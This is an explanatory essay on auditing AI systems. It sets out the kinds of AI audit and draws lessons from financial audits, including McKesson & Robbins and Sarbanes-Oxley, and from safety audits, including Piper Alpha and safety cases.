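# Auditing AI systems: testing the technology, examining the organisation, and what both take from financial and safety audits

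## What an audit is and what an AI audit can examine

An AI audit is a structured, independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated standard. It ends in a reported conclusion. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Auditing is far older than computing. Accountants audit company accounts, safety specialists audit factories and airlines, and since the 1950s social scientists have run "audit studies", field experiments in which they might send employers near-identical applications under different names. AI auditors borrow from all of these. Academic interest grew after 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review for the journal *Digital Society*, sorted the literature into a scheme that later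 writers still build on.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary technical standards. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. The auditee is the organisation whose system, records or conduct the auditor examines. The audit criteria are the requirements the auditee is judged against, which can include laws, published standards or the organisation's own policies.

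Evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that somebody else could verify. The auditor compares it with the criteria to produce findings. Each finding is that the auditee does or does not meet a requirement, and the auditor weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion. ISO expects most evidence to come from samples, because auditors have limited time and money, so how the auditor draws the sample affects how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

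Accountants explicitly include one more part, the people who rely on the result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide. Under its *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that should raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". Assurance here means the degree of confidence the conclusion gives those users. *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, applies the same structure inside a single company, where managers are responsible for the operations being examined and the board is the user of the report.

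Two of these parts, independence and the criteria, cause most of the problems in AI audits. ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, and always to act without bias or conflict of interest, but it accepts that small organisations cannot always separate the roles fully. ICAEW says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool is fair" would fail, because two competent auditors could interpret it differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. A criterion that specifies the groups, the measure and the largest tolerable gap would be much more likely to pass.

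### Two questions about one hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys software that scores CVs and passes the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. Over a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool passes on 300 of the men and 210 of the women. To check whether the tool selects fairly, an auditor can start by comparing those rates, 30% and 21%, or can feed the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. Both methods examine the tool's behaviour. Whether the gap amounts to a failure depends on the audit's criteria.

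Another auditor might examine the company's ability to discover and correct an unfair result, without ever opening the software. This auditor asks whether anyone at the company calculates selection rates, who receives the figures, whether that person has the authority to suspend the tool, and what happened the last time the figures looked wrong. The evidence comes from test logs, minutes, complaint files and interviews.

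Testing the tool and examining the company can lead to different conclusions. A tool may select evenly across groups at a company that never checks it, but that result is partly luck, and the vendor's next update may change it. A company with sound procedures may still have a tool with a large gap between groups, then notice the gap at the next quarterly review and fix it.

Some faults barely show up in group statistics. Mökander retells a case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil, in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job because of an error in a vetting system that many recruiters used. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode, and added an alleged criminal offence to her file. This error could have occurred even if men and women were selected at identical rates. An auditor who asked how the vendor confirmed identity matches, and how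 applicants could dispute them, would have been more likely to find it.

### Technology-focused and process-oriented audits

A technology-focused audit, which Mökander calls "technology-oriented" or "narrow", examines the properties and capabilities of an AI system, mostly by supplying inputs and measuring outputs. What he calls a "process-oriented" or "broad" audit examines the governance structures and quality management systems of the organisation behind the technology. These are the policies, roles, records and reviews the organisation uses to keep its products up to standard.

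Outsiders can often query a system without its owner's permission, so technology-focused audits are well suited to exposing discrimination that a company does not want to discuss. But the cause of a difference in outputs is seldom clear from the outputs alone. Process-oriented auditors can look for the cause, such as unrepresentative training data or poor testing before release, though they usually need the auditee's documents and staff to do so. Mökander found that researchers in the two traditions rarely engage with one another. He considered the approaches compatible and argued that auditors should include input-output tests in wider examinations of the organisation.

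The case for process-oriented auditing assumes that better procedures lead to better systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure that covers both process and outcomes, and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. They treat the link between governance and system behaviour as a widely accepted premise and acknowledge that a rigorous causal test would need long studies across many domains. Their position is reasonable, but without such a test, good paperwork alone is weak evidence about what a system does.

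### Technical, legal and ethical approaches

Mökander's second distinction concerns the yardstick. Auditors who take a technical approach judge a system against specifications for properties such as accuracy, robustness and safety. A legal approach takes its criteria from legislation. An ethical approach uses voluntary principles that go beyond the law, either the company's own or those of a body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Because this distinction concerns what the auditor measures against, and the earlier one concerns what the auditor examines, the two cross. For the hiring tool they give six different audit questions:

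| | Technical criteria | Legal criteria | Ethical criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology-focused** | Do the scores predict job performance as accurately as the vendor specified? | Do selection rates for men and women stay within the limits of discrimination law? | Does the tool mark down career breaks, contrary to the employer's published principles? |
| **Process-oriented** | Do staff test every new version against the specification before release? | Does the company keep the records and make the checks that the law requires? | Does a named person apply the principles, with the power to stop the tool? |

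Real audits fall into these cells, though not always neatly. Márcio Silva and colleagues tested technology against legal criteria when they examined Facebook's advertisement delivery in 2020 and found breaches of political advertising law. In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an independent auditor to assess whether its use of AI matched its published ethics principles, which was largely a question about process. Mökander treats the technical, legal and ethical approaches as a continuum, since a lawyer generally needs somebody to measure discrimination in order to prove it.

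### Where the system ends

A technology-focused auditor also has to decide whether to examine only the model or the whole system. In the hiring example, the model is the trained component that turns a CV into a score. The system also includes the software that extracts text from the CV, the screen that displays the ranking, and arguably the recruiter who reads it. An audit of the model alone could miss bias in the system, for example if the model scores men and women evenly but recruiters overrule it mainly when it favours women.

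Auditors have tended to examine the model rather than the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 papers about audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. It cites an earlier survey in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. It also describes researchers who claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only measures of the model, such as the share of real cases it catches (its sensitivity). The AstraZeneca audit faced an organisational limit, because outside partners had supplied training data and models, which restricted what the company and its auditors could examine.

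Some writers think audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should cover the whole firm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it to customers, and that auditors should therefore examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together.

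### Internal and external audits

ISO classifies audits by who carries them out. In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Second-party and third-party audits are external. A customer or another party with an interest in the organisation conducts a second-party audit, as when the employer checks the hiring tool's vendor before signing a contract. An independent auditing organisation or a public authority conducts a third-party audit.

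Internal auditors can work before release and send problems straight back to the developers. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because practice varies between organisations and companies rarely publish the results. External auditors avoid that objection, but if they start only after a system is in use, harm can spread while they work. They may also lack data that employees can easily access. An internal audit department can still have some of the independence an audit requires if it reports to the board, outside the product team's chain of command, whereas a consultant who helped design the tool has very little.

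### Evaluations, inspections, certificates and impact assessments

Auditing shares methods with several related activities, and in practice the terms overlap. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In *Audit Cards* (2025), the evaluation is a test run on the model during the audit, and the audit is the formal process around it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which characterises a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An auditor may do both. A test showing that the hiring model agrees with a panel of experts on 87% of applicants produces an evaluation result. That result becomes audit evidence when an independent person compares it with a stated requirement and reports the conclusion to people who will rely on it.

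ISO (2020) groups testing, inspection and certification as conformity assessment, which establishes whether something meets specified requirements. An inspector examines a product, process, service or installation and determines whether it conforms to specific requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Inspection therefore overlaps heavily with a technology-focused audit. But under the ISO definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Inspection*, an inspection scheme can stop at examination, whereas an audit has to end in a conclusion.

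Certification is a third party's statement that an organisation has demonstrated that it fulfils specified requirements. This definition combines the entries *Certification* and *Attestation* in the glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, which reproduces the ISO wording. According to an accompanying note, such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. An audit may supply the grounds for a certificate, or it may end in a list of faults and no certificate.

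An impact assessment starts from the people a system affects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes algorithmic risk assessment, which considers possible effects on society before a system goes into use, from algorithmic impact evaluation, which considers effects on users or a population afterwards. The organisation that plans to use the system can carry out an impact assessment without an independent examiner.

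### Who wants AI audits, and what they mean by the word

Both governments and companies have reasons to want AI audits. Governments need a way to check whether companies follow their AI rules, and New York City and the European Union have passed laws requiring independent checks of certain systems. For companies, an audit can reveal a fault before customers or journalists find it, and can reassure a hesitant buyer or insurer. Brundage and colleagues also argue that without credible audits, careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage, because they pay for safety work while careless rivals spend less and make the same promises.

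People who agree that audits are desirable disagree about what an audit is. *Impact Matters!* (2026) defines it broadly as any independent assessment of a chosen target against articulated expectations, with accountability as the aim. *Audit Cards* confines the term, for its own purposes, to formalised evaluations of models or systems by an organisation. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for the examination of outcomes and use "assurance" when the examiner also looks at process, a usage they trace to business accounting. That usage is hard to reconcile with the IAASB standard, where assurance is about the confidence of the report's users, whatever the subject matter. The auditor's role is also unsettled. Fewer than half of the 58 papers that Davis and colleagues reviewed use the word "auditor", and those that do often do not state the auditor's position and qualifications.

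This looseness matters most where an audit has legal or commercial consequences. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "audit" in a law may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. The vendor of the hiring tool could advertise its product as "audited" after either.

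## Financial audits: testing the figures and testing the controls

Over almost two centuries, laws and professional standards have narrowed what "audited" means in company accounting. Auditors cannot check every transaction, and they get most of their evidence from the people they are examining. Much of their method deals with these two difficulties.

### From checking the books to assessing risk

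In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people form a company by registering it, without a royal charter or a private Act of Parliament. A select committee under William Gladstone had investigated fraudulent companies, considered whether easier registration would produce more of them, and recommended regular, audited accounts as a safeguard. According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from an official British investigation of the audit market, the Act required directors to draw up a "full and fair" balance sheet and give it to the auditors at least 28 days before the shareholders' meeting. The auditors could inspect the books and call on the company's staff for help. They had 14 days to confirm the accounts or report specially on them, and every shareholder received a copy of the result.

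These provisions worked badly. Shareholders appointed at least one auditor, but the Act did not ensure that auditors were independent or competent. Parliament made audits optional in 1856. The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878 after falsifying its balance sheets to hide massive losses. Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies in 1900, but the law did not restrict auditing to people with recognised qualifications or special experience until 1948.

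The courts, meanwhile, decided how thoroughly an auditor had to check a company's figures. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the auditors had relied on a manager's false figures for the stock in hand, and the Court of Appeal did not hold them negligent. Lord Justice Lindley said, "It is no part of an auditor's duty to take stock." Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", who could trust the company's established staff until something looked suspicious.

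Early auditors mostly compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. Mökander places the next big change in the 1980s, with the rise of risk-based auditing, in which auditors also assess the company's processes and look for risks in advance. Sampling and reviews of internal procedures were already common by the 1930s, but the risk-based approach added an explicit way to decide how much of each kind of work an audit needs.

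### Two kinds of evidence

A substantive test examines a balance or a transaction directly. To test receivables, the money that customers owe, the auditor can write to customers and ask how much they owe. To test inventory, the auditor can watch the company's count and recount some of the items.

A test of controls examines the procedures that produce the figures. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every payment above $10,000. To test that control, the auditor picks some payments above $10,000 and looks for the second approval.

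Auditors usually test both figures and controls on samples. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), gives an example. An auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one-twentieth of the total, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 and compares it with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong. If that limit is $50,000, the projected overstatement is too large. A projection of $10,000 would be comfortably below the limit, but $48,000 would be too close, because a different sample might easily have given a figure above it.

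Tests of controls estimate the rate of deviations, or cases where staff did not follow the procedure. Suppose the auditor can tolerate a rate of 5%. Under the standard, 60 items with no deviations may be good enough, while two or more deviations may be too many. If staff skipped the approval 5% of the time, the chance of finding no deviations in a sample of 60 would be only about 4.6% (0.95 to the power of 60), but the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 42%. A missing approval does not prove that the payment was wrong, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than deviations from the control.

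A large sample does not help if the auditor draws it from the wrong records. The PCAOB gives the example of unpaid bills that a company has left out of its books. The auditor cannot find them by sampling the recorded bills and has to start elsewhere, for instance with payments the company made after the year ended.

This split resembles the one between technology-focused and process-oriented AI audits. Comparing the hiring tool's selection rates for men and women is close to a substantive test, because the rates are the outcome itself, while checking whether anyone carried out the quarterly fairness review is a test of a control. Financial auditors, however, routinely use both kinds of evidence to support one conclusion about the same figures, and they have a model for deciding how much of one kind can substitute for the other.

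### The audit risk model

The usual form of the model is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

The definitions below follow the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010). A misstatement is an error or a fraudulent entry, and it is material if it is large or important enough to matter to the people who rely on the accounts.

- **Audit risk (AR)** is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement.
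- **Inherent risk (IR)** is the susceptibility of an item to material misstatement before considering any controls. It is higher for an estimate of future losses on loans than for cash in a bank account.
- **Control risk (CR)** is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time.
- **Detection risk (DR)** is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a material misstatement that exists.

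The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them, because they belong to the company. Detection risk depends on the auditor's work. The auditor therefore chooses a target for audit risk, assesses the other two risks, and calculates how much detection risk is acceptable.

If the target audit risk is 5%, the inherent risk is 0.8 and the control risk is 0.5, detection risk can be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.125. Of a hundred such accounts, 80 would start with a material misstatement. The controls would stop 40 of those misstatements, and the auditor's procedures could miss 5 of the remaining 40.

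If the auditor finds that staff ignore the controls, control risk rises to 1 and the permitted detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0625. The auditor then needs more direct testing. To see how much more, suppose that a material misstatement would show up as errors in at least 5% of invoices, and that the auditor will accept the account only if every invoice in a random sample is correct:

| Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Correct invoices needed |
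|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 41 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 55 |

Good controls can therefore greatly reduce the amount of direct testing needed. But under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who plans to rely on controls needs evidence from testing them before assessing control risk below the maximum, and a well-written manual is not enough.

The 5% target is also easy to misread as the share of clean reports that are wrong. In the first example, the auditor would pass the 60 correct accounts and the 5 with errors the audit missed. About 8% of those 65 would be wrong, which is the figure that matters to somebody holding a clean report.

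The numbers are less exact than they look. The appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard includes a version of the formula that splits detection risk into two parts, but warns that the model is not a complete mathematical formula. The inputs are the auditor's own judgements, and the appendix assumes that errors unrelated to sampling are negligible. It also treats the risks as independent, which they are not when the same person can override the controls and forge the evidence. The model is most useful for planning. Whether anyone could estimate its terms for an AI system is a separate problem.

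### Materiality and the auditor's opinion

Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million, and the auditor judges that an error of $500,000 would change an investor's decision. The auditor uses that sum as the materiality threshold and sets lower limits for individual accounts, because several small errors can add up to a large one.

In the Federal Register (1999), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, cite a professional standard under which auditors consider materiality both when they plan the work and when they judge the accounts. Materiality depends on more than size. A $20,000 typing mistake may need only a correction, but a $20,000 fraud by the finance director casts doubt on everything else the director told the auditor.

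At the end, the auditor gives one of four opinions:

- An unqualified, or "clean", opinion states that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion states that they do so except for a specified matter.
- An adverse opinion states that the accounts as a whole are materially wrong.
- With a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence.

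If a company refused to let the auditor into a warehouse, the auditor might issue a qualified opinion. A disclaimer would be more likely if the warehouse held most of the company's assets.

Even a clean opinion provides only "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee that the figures are correct. It means the auditor has reduced audit risk to a level that professional standards treat as acceptably low.

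### McKesson & Robbins: good records of goods that did not exist

McKesson & Robbins was an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The auditors Price, Waterhouse & Co. certified its accounts for 1937, which showed assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of this was fictitious, made up of $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables and $75,000 of cash. The fraud came to light in December 1938, and the regulator published its findings two years later in a release that SEC (1968) reprints.

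McKesson's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a convicted fraudster. He and three brothers, also living under false names, invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them until an agent sold them abroad, while a Montreal banking firm handled the money. The suppliers, agent and bank were fictitious or fronts. The foreign customers were real companies, but had not made these purchases. For 1937 the brothers recorded about $18.2 million of sales that never took place.

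The American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised the auditors' testimony for its members and put the 1937 audit at 21,000 hours. The auditors compared inventory sheets with stock records, and prices with invoices and trade journals. They also received confirmations of the stock from the five suppliers, posted directly to the auditors' own offices, but these were forged.

The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers who supposedly owed money. Baxter (1999), in *McKesson & Robbins*, traces both omissions to 1924, when the firm agreed to them as it took on the audit. The auditors later suggested to Coster that they write to customers, but he asked them not to. They thought it unnecessary anyway, partly because customers appeared to pay so reliably. According to TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays*, one of the firm's staff exclaimed when the news broke, "Why, that's the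 best-run department in the business."

The auditors had also spent too little time on the two units that contained the fraud. Those units reported about 30% of the company's assets but received only about 3% of the auditors' time, or roughly 630 of 21,000 hours. The rest went to honest parts of the company, mostly wholesale houses.

Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system of controls could withstand a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the extra auditing needed to catch them. The SEC accepted that the audits had broadly conformed "in form" to what the profession then required, but blamed the auditors for a lack of vigilance. It also rejected checking every transaction as the remedy. The same staff would only have read more fictitious documents. A larger sample reduces the risk of missing a problem by chance, but here the conspirators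 had written all the documents being sampled.

Evidence the Musicas could not easily fake would have helped. The SEC concluded that inspecting inventories and confirming receivables should have exposed the overstatement, and many accountants already did both voluntarily. The American profession made these steps normal practice in 1939. *Statements on Auditing Procedure* explained that an auditor could attend the stocktaking, watch how staff counted, and ask for test counts. American auditors could no longer rely on the records alone in the way Lindley had allowed in 1896. The forged letters from Canada showed that confirmations alone were not enough, so the SEC also wanted auditors to verify independently that unfamiliar agents were reliable.

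An AI auditor who only reads a developer's test logs is in a similar position. The logs may be complete, consistent and well organised but still inaccurate, which the auditor could check by rerunning some of the tests.

### Auditing the controls under section 404

The SEC also found that the McKesson auditors' review of the company's internal controls was unsatisfactory, and that many accountants treated such reviews "in entirely too casual a manner". In 2002, after accounting scandals at companies including Enron, a client of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, Congress made examining controls a separate legal duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404(a) of the Act requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to test those controls and report on the managers'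 assessment, though smaller and newer companies are exempt.

The auditor examines how the controls work, tests whether staff apply them, and evaluates any faults. A "material weakness" is a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error getting past the controls. Managers who find even one cannot call the controls effective. The auditor normally does this work together with the audit of the accounts but gives an opinion on each, and the two opinions can differ. If the auditor finds a large error and the company corrects it before publication, the accounts may deserve a clean opinion even though the controls do not, because they missed the error.

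The best recent figures on cost come from *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. When companies lost their exemption from section 404(b), their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, and generally levelled off the following year. Larger companies paid more in total but less in proportion to their assets. These figures leave out much of the internal cost, such as staff time, which companies rarely record separately. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a House subcommittee that financial regulation also has important indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size, so exempting small companies might not remove them all.

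Benefits are harder to measure. Cunningham's testimony to the same subcommittee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), discusses the Act's benefits in terms of restatements, early warning and reporting quality. A restatement corrects accounts a company has already published, so fewer restatements could mean better accounts. A 2013 GAO report found that exempt companies generally restated their accounts more often than companies whose auditors tested the controls.

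In its 2025 study, the GAO examined 100 companies that had restated their financial statements. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). This is weak evidence that control audits improve controls. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in seven even if the groups did not differ. All 100 companies had made serious errors, so the comparison cannot show how many errors the control audits prevented. Exempt companies are also smaller, and small companies may have weaker controls whatever their auditors do. The GAO cautions that neither this sample nor the one behind its fee figures represents all public companies.

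Whether the benefit justifies the cost is still disputed. In May 2026 the SEC proposed simpler rules under which about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed would by default need no auditor's report on their controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supported simplification but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal as it stood, arguing that it would turn an exemption Congress had intended as a temporary stage for newer companies into a permanent default. Accounting firms have a financial reason to resist the proposal, and Umesh (2026) reported in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that they were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees.

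### Are audits a ritual?

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a more basic criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification". In Mökander's summary, auditors do look into possible fraud, but their main function is to provide reassurance.

Power argues that because auditors cannot recheck all of an organisation's work, they increasingly examine its systems for controlling that work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, with plenty of records and sign-offs, whether or not the underlying work improves. Outsiders can rarely judge how good an audit was, so a clean report reassures them even when the evidence behind it is weak. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, people usually demand more auditing. The McKesson case fits much of this description, as the expertly forged paperwork reassured both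 the auditors and the investors.

One reply is that comfort can be worth having. Mökander accepts that no audit removes every risk, but argues that a regular and transparent procedure can help parties with competing interests trust each other. This holds if the procedure would have caught a serious problem, but if the auditors would have passed almost anything, the trust leaves people worse off because they stop checking for themselves.

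The SEC's 1940 conclusions contain a better defence. The SEC regarded discovering gross overstatements as a major purpose of an audit, and it traced the McKesson failure to specific omissions that the profession could correct. An auditor who attends the stocktaking may find an empty warehouse, so the visit is more than a ritual. Defenders can also argue that some managers never attempt fraud because they expect somebody to count the goods. This deterrence is plausible but hard to detect in the data, and the figures on section 404 are too weak to show how large it is.

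Power's criticism therefore applies most strongly to audits that examine only the auditee's own paperwork. Readers need to know which kind of audit they are relying on. After McKesson, the SEC recommended that auditors state in their certificate whether their work was adequate to support an independent opinion, and which generally accepted procedures they had omitted and why.

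## Safety audits: inspections, management systems and safety culture

Safety checking began with visits to the workplace. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children's hours in textile mills and provided for four government inspectors, who could enter a mill and question the people working there. An Act of 1844 extended the law to physical hazards and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. Injuries and deaths at work were common in this period. According to Mökander, safety auditing became one way to hold employers responsible as workers formed unions and demanded better conditions.

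An inspector can easily see whether a machine has its safety fence. But a mechanic may take the fence off the next day to clear a jam. Whether it goes back on depends on who is responsible for replacing it, who checks, and how managers treat a worker who stops the machine to complain. These arrangements are part of the safety management system, the safety equivalent of a quality management system. An auditor of that system examines whether the company would notice the missing fence without an inspector.

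The engineer Nancy Leveson gave another reason to look beyond the equipment in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she argued that accidents often arise from flawed requirements and from interactions between parts that all work as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded during the descent, and the software took the signal for a landing and shut off the engines too early. Nobody had told the programmers to make the software ignore the jolt, but the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed, so an inspector who tested each part separately would have passed them all.

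Mökander attributes to Leveson the claim that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors. That share is hard to establish, because an investigator who looks for a bad decision behind a broken part will usually find one. Even if these problems cause only some accidents, that is enough to justify auditing how a company writes its requirements and how its teams tell each other about changes.

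### Piper Alpha: a permit system that nobody checked properly

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the British part of the North Sea. Explosions and fires destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. "I imagined it would be concerned with hardware," he later recalled in a speech quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, but he soon decided that the management of safety was fundamental.

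The platform used permits to work, which are forms that authorise a maintenance job and show the operators which equipment is out of use. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses Cullen's report, gives the most likely sequence of events. Maintenance staff had one permit to repair a spare pump and a second to test the relief valve on its pipework. They removed the valve, did not finish the job by the end of the shift, and left a loosely fitted metal cover in its place. Their supervisor returned the second permit to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got.

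Staff had not cross-referenced the two permits and had probably filed them in different offices. When the main pump failed that night, the control-room staff knew only about the repair permit, so they had the spare pump put back into service. Flammable liquid leaked from the cover and exploded.

Several people were responsible for noticing that the permit system did not work. The platform's lead safety operator monitored it and reported no problems. Managers made no independent check and assumed from the lack of bad news that all was well, although a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns at company headquarters that year. Occidental had also pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death, which a permit problem had helped to cause. In a speech for the disaster's thirtieth anniversary, Cullen repeated his finding that staff had routinely operated the system "in a casual and unsafe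 manner".

The Department of Energy inspected the platform in June 1987 and in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Its inspectors examined samples of the installation to judge the safety of the whole. Vielvoye (1990) quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". Permits often lacked signatures and gas-test results, which an inspector could have discovered by reading old forms. Operators also often signed off jobs without visiting the worksite, which an inspector could have discovered only by checking some permits against the equipment itself.

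Other checks did find faults, but the company acted too slowly on them or not at all. In 1983, auditors of the fire protection recommended that the company stop switching the platform's diesel fire pumps to manual control whenever divers were in the water. The practice continued, and on the night of the disaster nobody could reach the pumps to start them. Tests in May 1988 showed that about half the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module where the fires were worst. A project to replace the pipes was already behind schedule.

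Cullen accepted that the department had too few inspectors, but he doubted that inspections of this type could ever show how well an operator managed safety. The government described this criticism in milder terms that are hard to reconcile with Cullen's phrase "little use". According to Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Cullen had not questioned the effectiveness of the inspections "in its own terms".

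### The safety case

Cullen's main recommendation was that every offshore operator should prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain made this law in 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined the regulations.

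Under Cullen's scheme, the operator has to show that its safety management system is adequate, that it has identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people on the platform have a temporary refuge and a safe way off. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can refuse a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

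In one part of a safety case, the operator might claim that the crew could survive a large gas fire long enough to escape. To support this, it might argue that the refuge walls would hold for two hours, that at least one escape route would stay open, and that the crew would know what to do. The evidence could be fire tests on the wall panels, computer models of the fire and records of drills.

A reviewer can challenge the evidence, for example by watching a drill to see whether the records are accurate. The reviewer can also challenge the reasoning, for example by pointing out that even if the walls hold for two hours, smoke may come in through the ventilation and kill people much sooner. On Piper Alpha, 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters while they waited for instructions.

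The operator has to audit the management system described in its safety case regularly, and update the case at intervals and after any significant change. The regulator decides whether to accept the case before a new installation starts work, reviews a selection of the operator's audits, and carries out its own audits and inspections.

Cullen wanted operators to write the safety argument because he thought detailed rules had fallen behind the technology. The rules also encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of wider safety, and discouraged sound new ideas. Operators also know their own equipment best, but they may leave out a hazard that they have overlooked or would prefer not to pay to control. The reviewer then has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than finding a mistake in what is written.

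### How auditors carry out a safety audit

Mökander quotes Allford and Carson's definition of safety auditing as comparing what a business does with what it says it does and what the law requires. For example, a small team might spend a week auditing the permit system at a chemical plant that issued 600 permits in the past year.

The team starts with documents. It compares the plant's written procedure with the law, reads accident reports and the last audit's findings, and draws a random sample of 60 permits, nine of which have no gas-test result.

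The auditors then walk the site. They take that day's permits to the equipment and check that the right valves are locked. They also stop at jobs they happen to see and ask for the permit, because a job done without one, like an unrecorded bill, won't turn up in a sample of the records.

The auditors then interview people at different levels, preferably without their managers in the room. They might ask a night-shift operator to explain how she hands over a half-finished repair and what happens when a permit delays production. If a manager says every handover takes 20 minutes and three operators say it takes two minutes, the auditors can watch a handover.

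By this stage the auditors have a written rule, records and some knowledge of what people do. Where these conflict, the auditors have to work out why. Workers may be ignoring a good procedure, or the procedure may be out of date and impossible to follow.

A useful finding is specific enough for somebody else to check. "Nine of 60 sampled permits lack the gas-test result that the procedure requires" is better than "permit discipline is weak". The plant then decides on a corrective action, sets a deadline and makes someone responsible for it. If the results are missing because five maintenance crews share two gas detectors, a reminder email will not help much, but buying more detectors might. The audit team or the plant's own staff should later check new permits, since a manager can mark an action as complete without fixing the problem.

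### Do inspections reduce injuries?

It is hard to tell whether safety checks work by comparing workplaces before and after an inspection, because inspectors often go to places that have just had an unusually bad year. The next year would probably have been better even without an inspection.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by using inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random. It compared changes in injuries and other outcomes at 409 inspected workplaces with those at 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but did not.

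Levine (2012) told a House of Representatives committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical bills and lost wages. The researchers found no discernible effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

Costs fell by more than injuries did. At these rates, a typical group of firms that would otherwise have had 100 injuries costing $1 million would have had 91 costing $740,000. The average cost of an injury would fall from $10,000 to about $8,100, which suggests that inspections may have prevented some of the more serious injuries. The lower average is also some evidence that employers did not merely stop reporting small accidents, because hiding cheap injuries would have raised the average cost of the rest.

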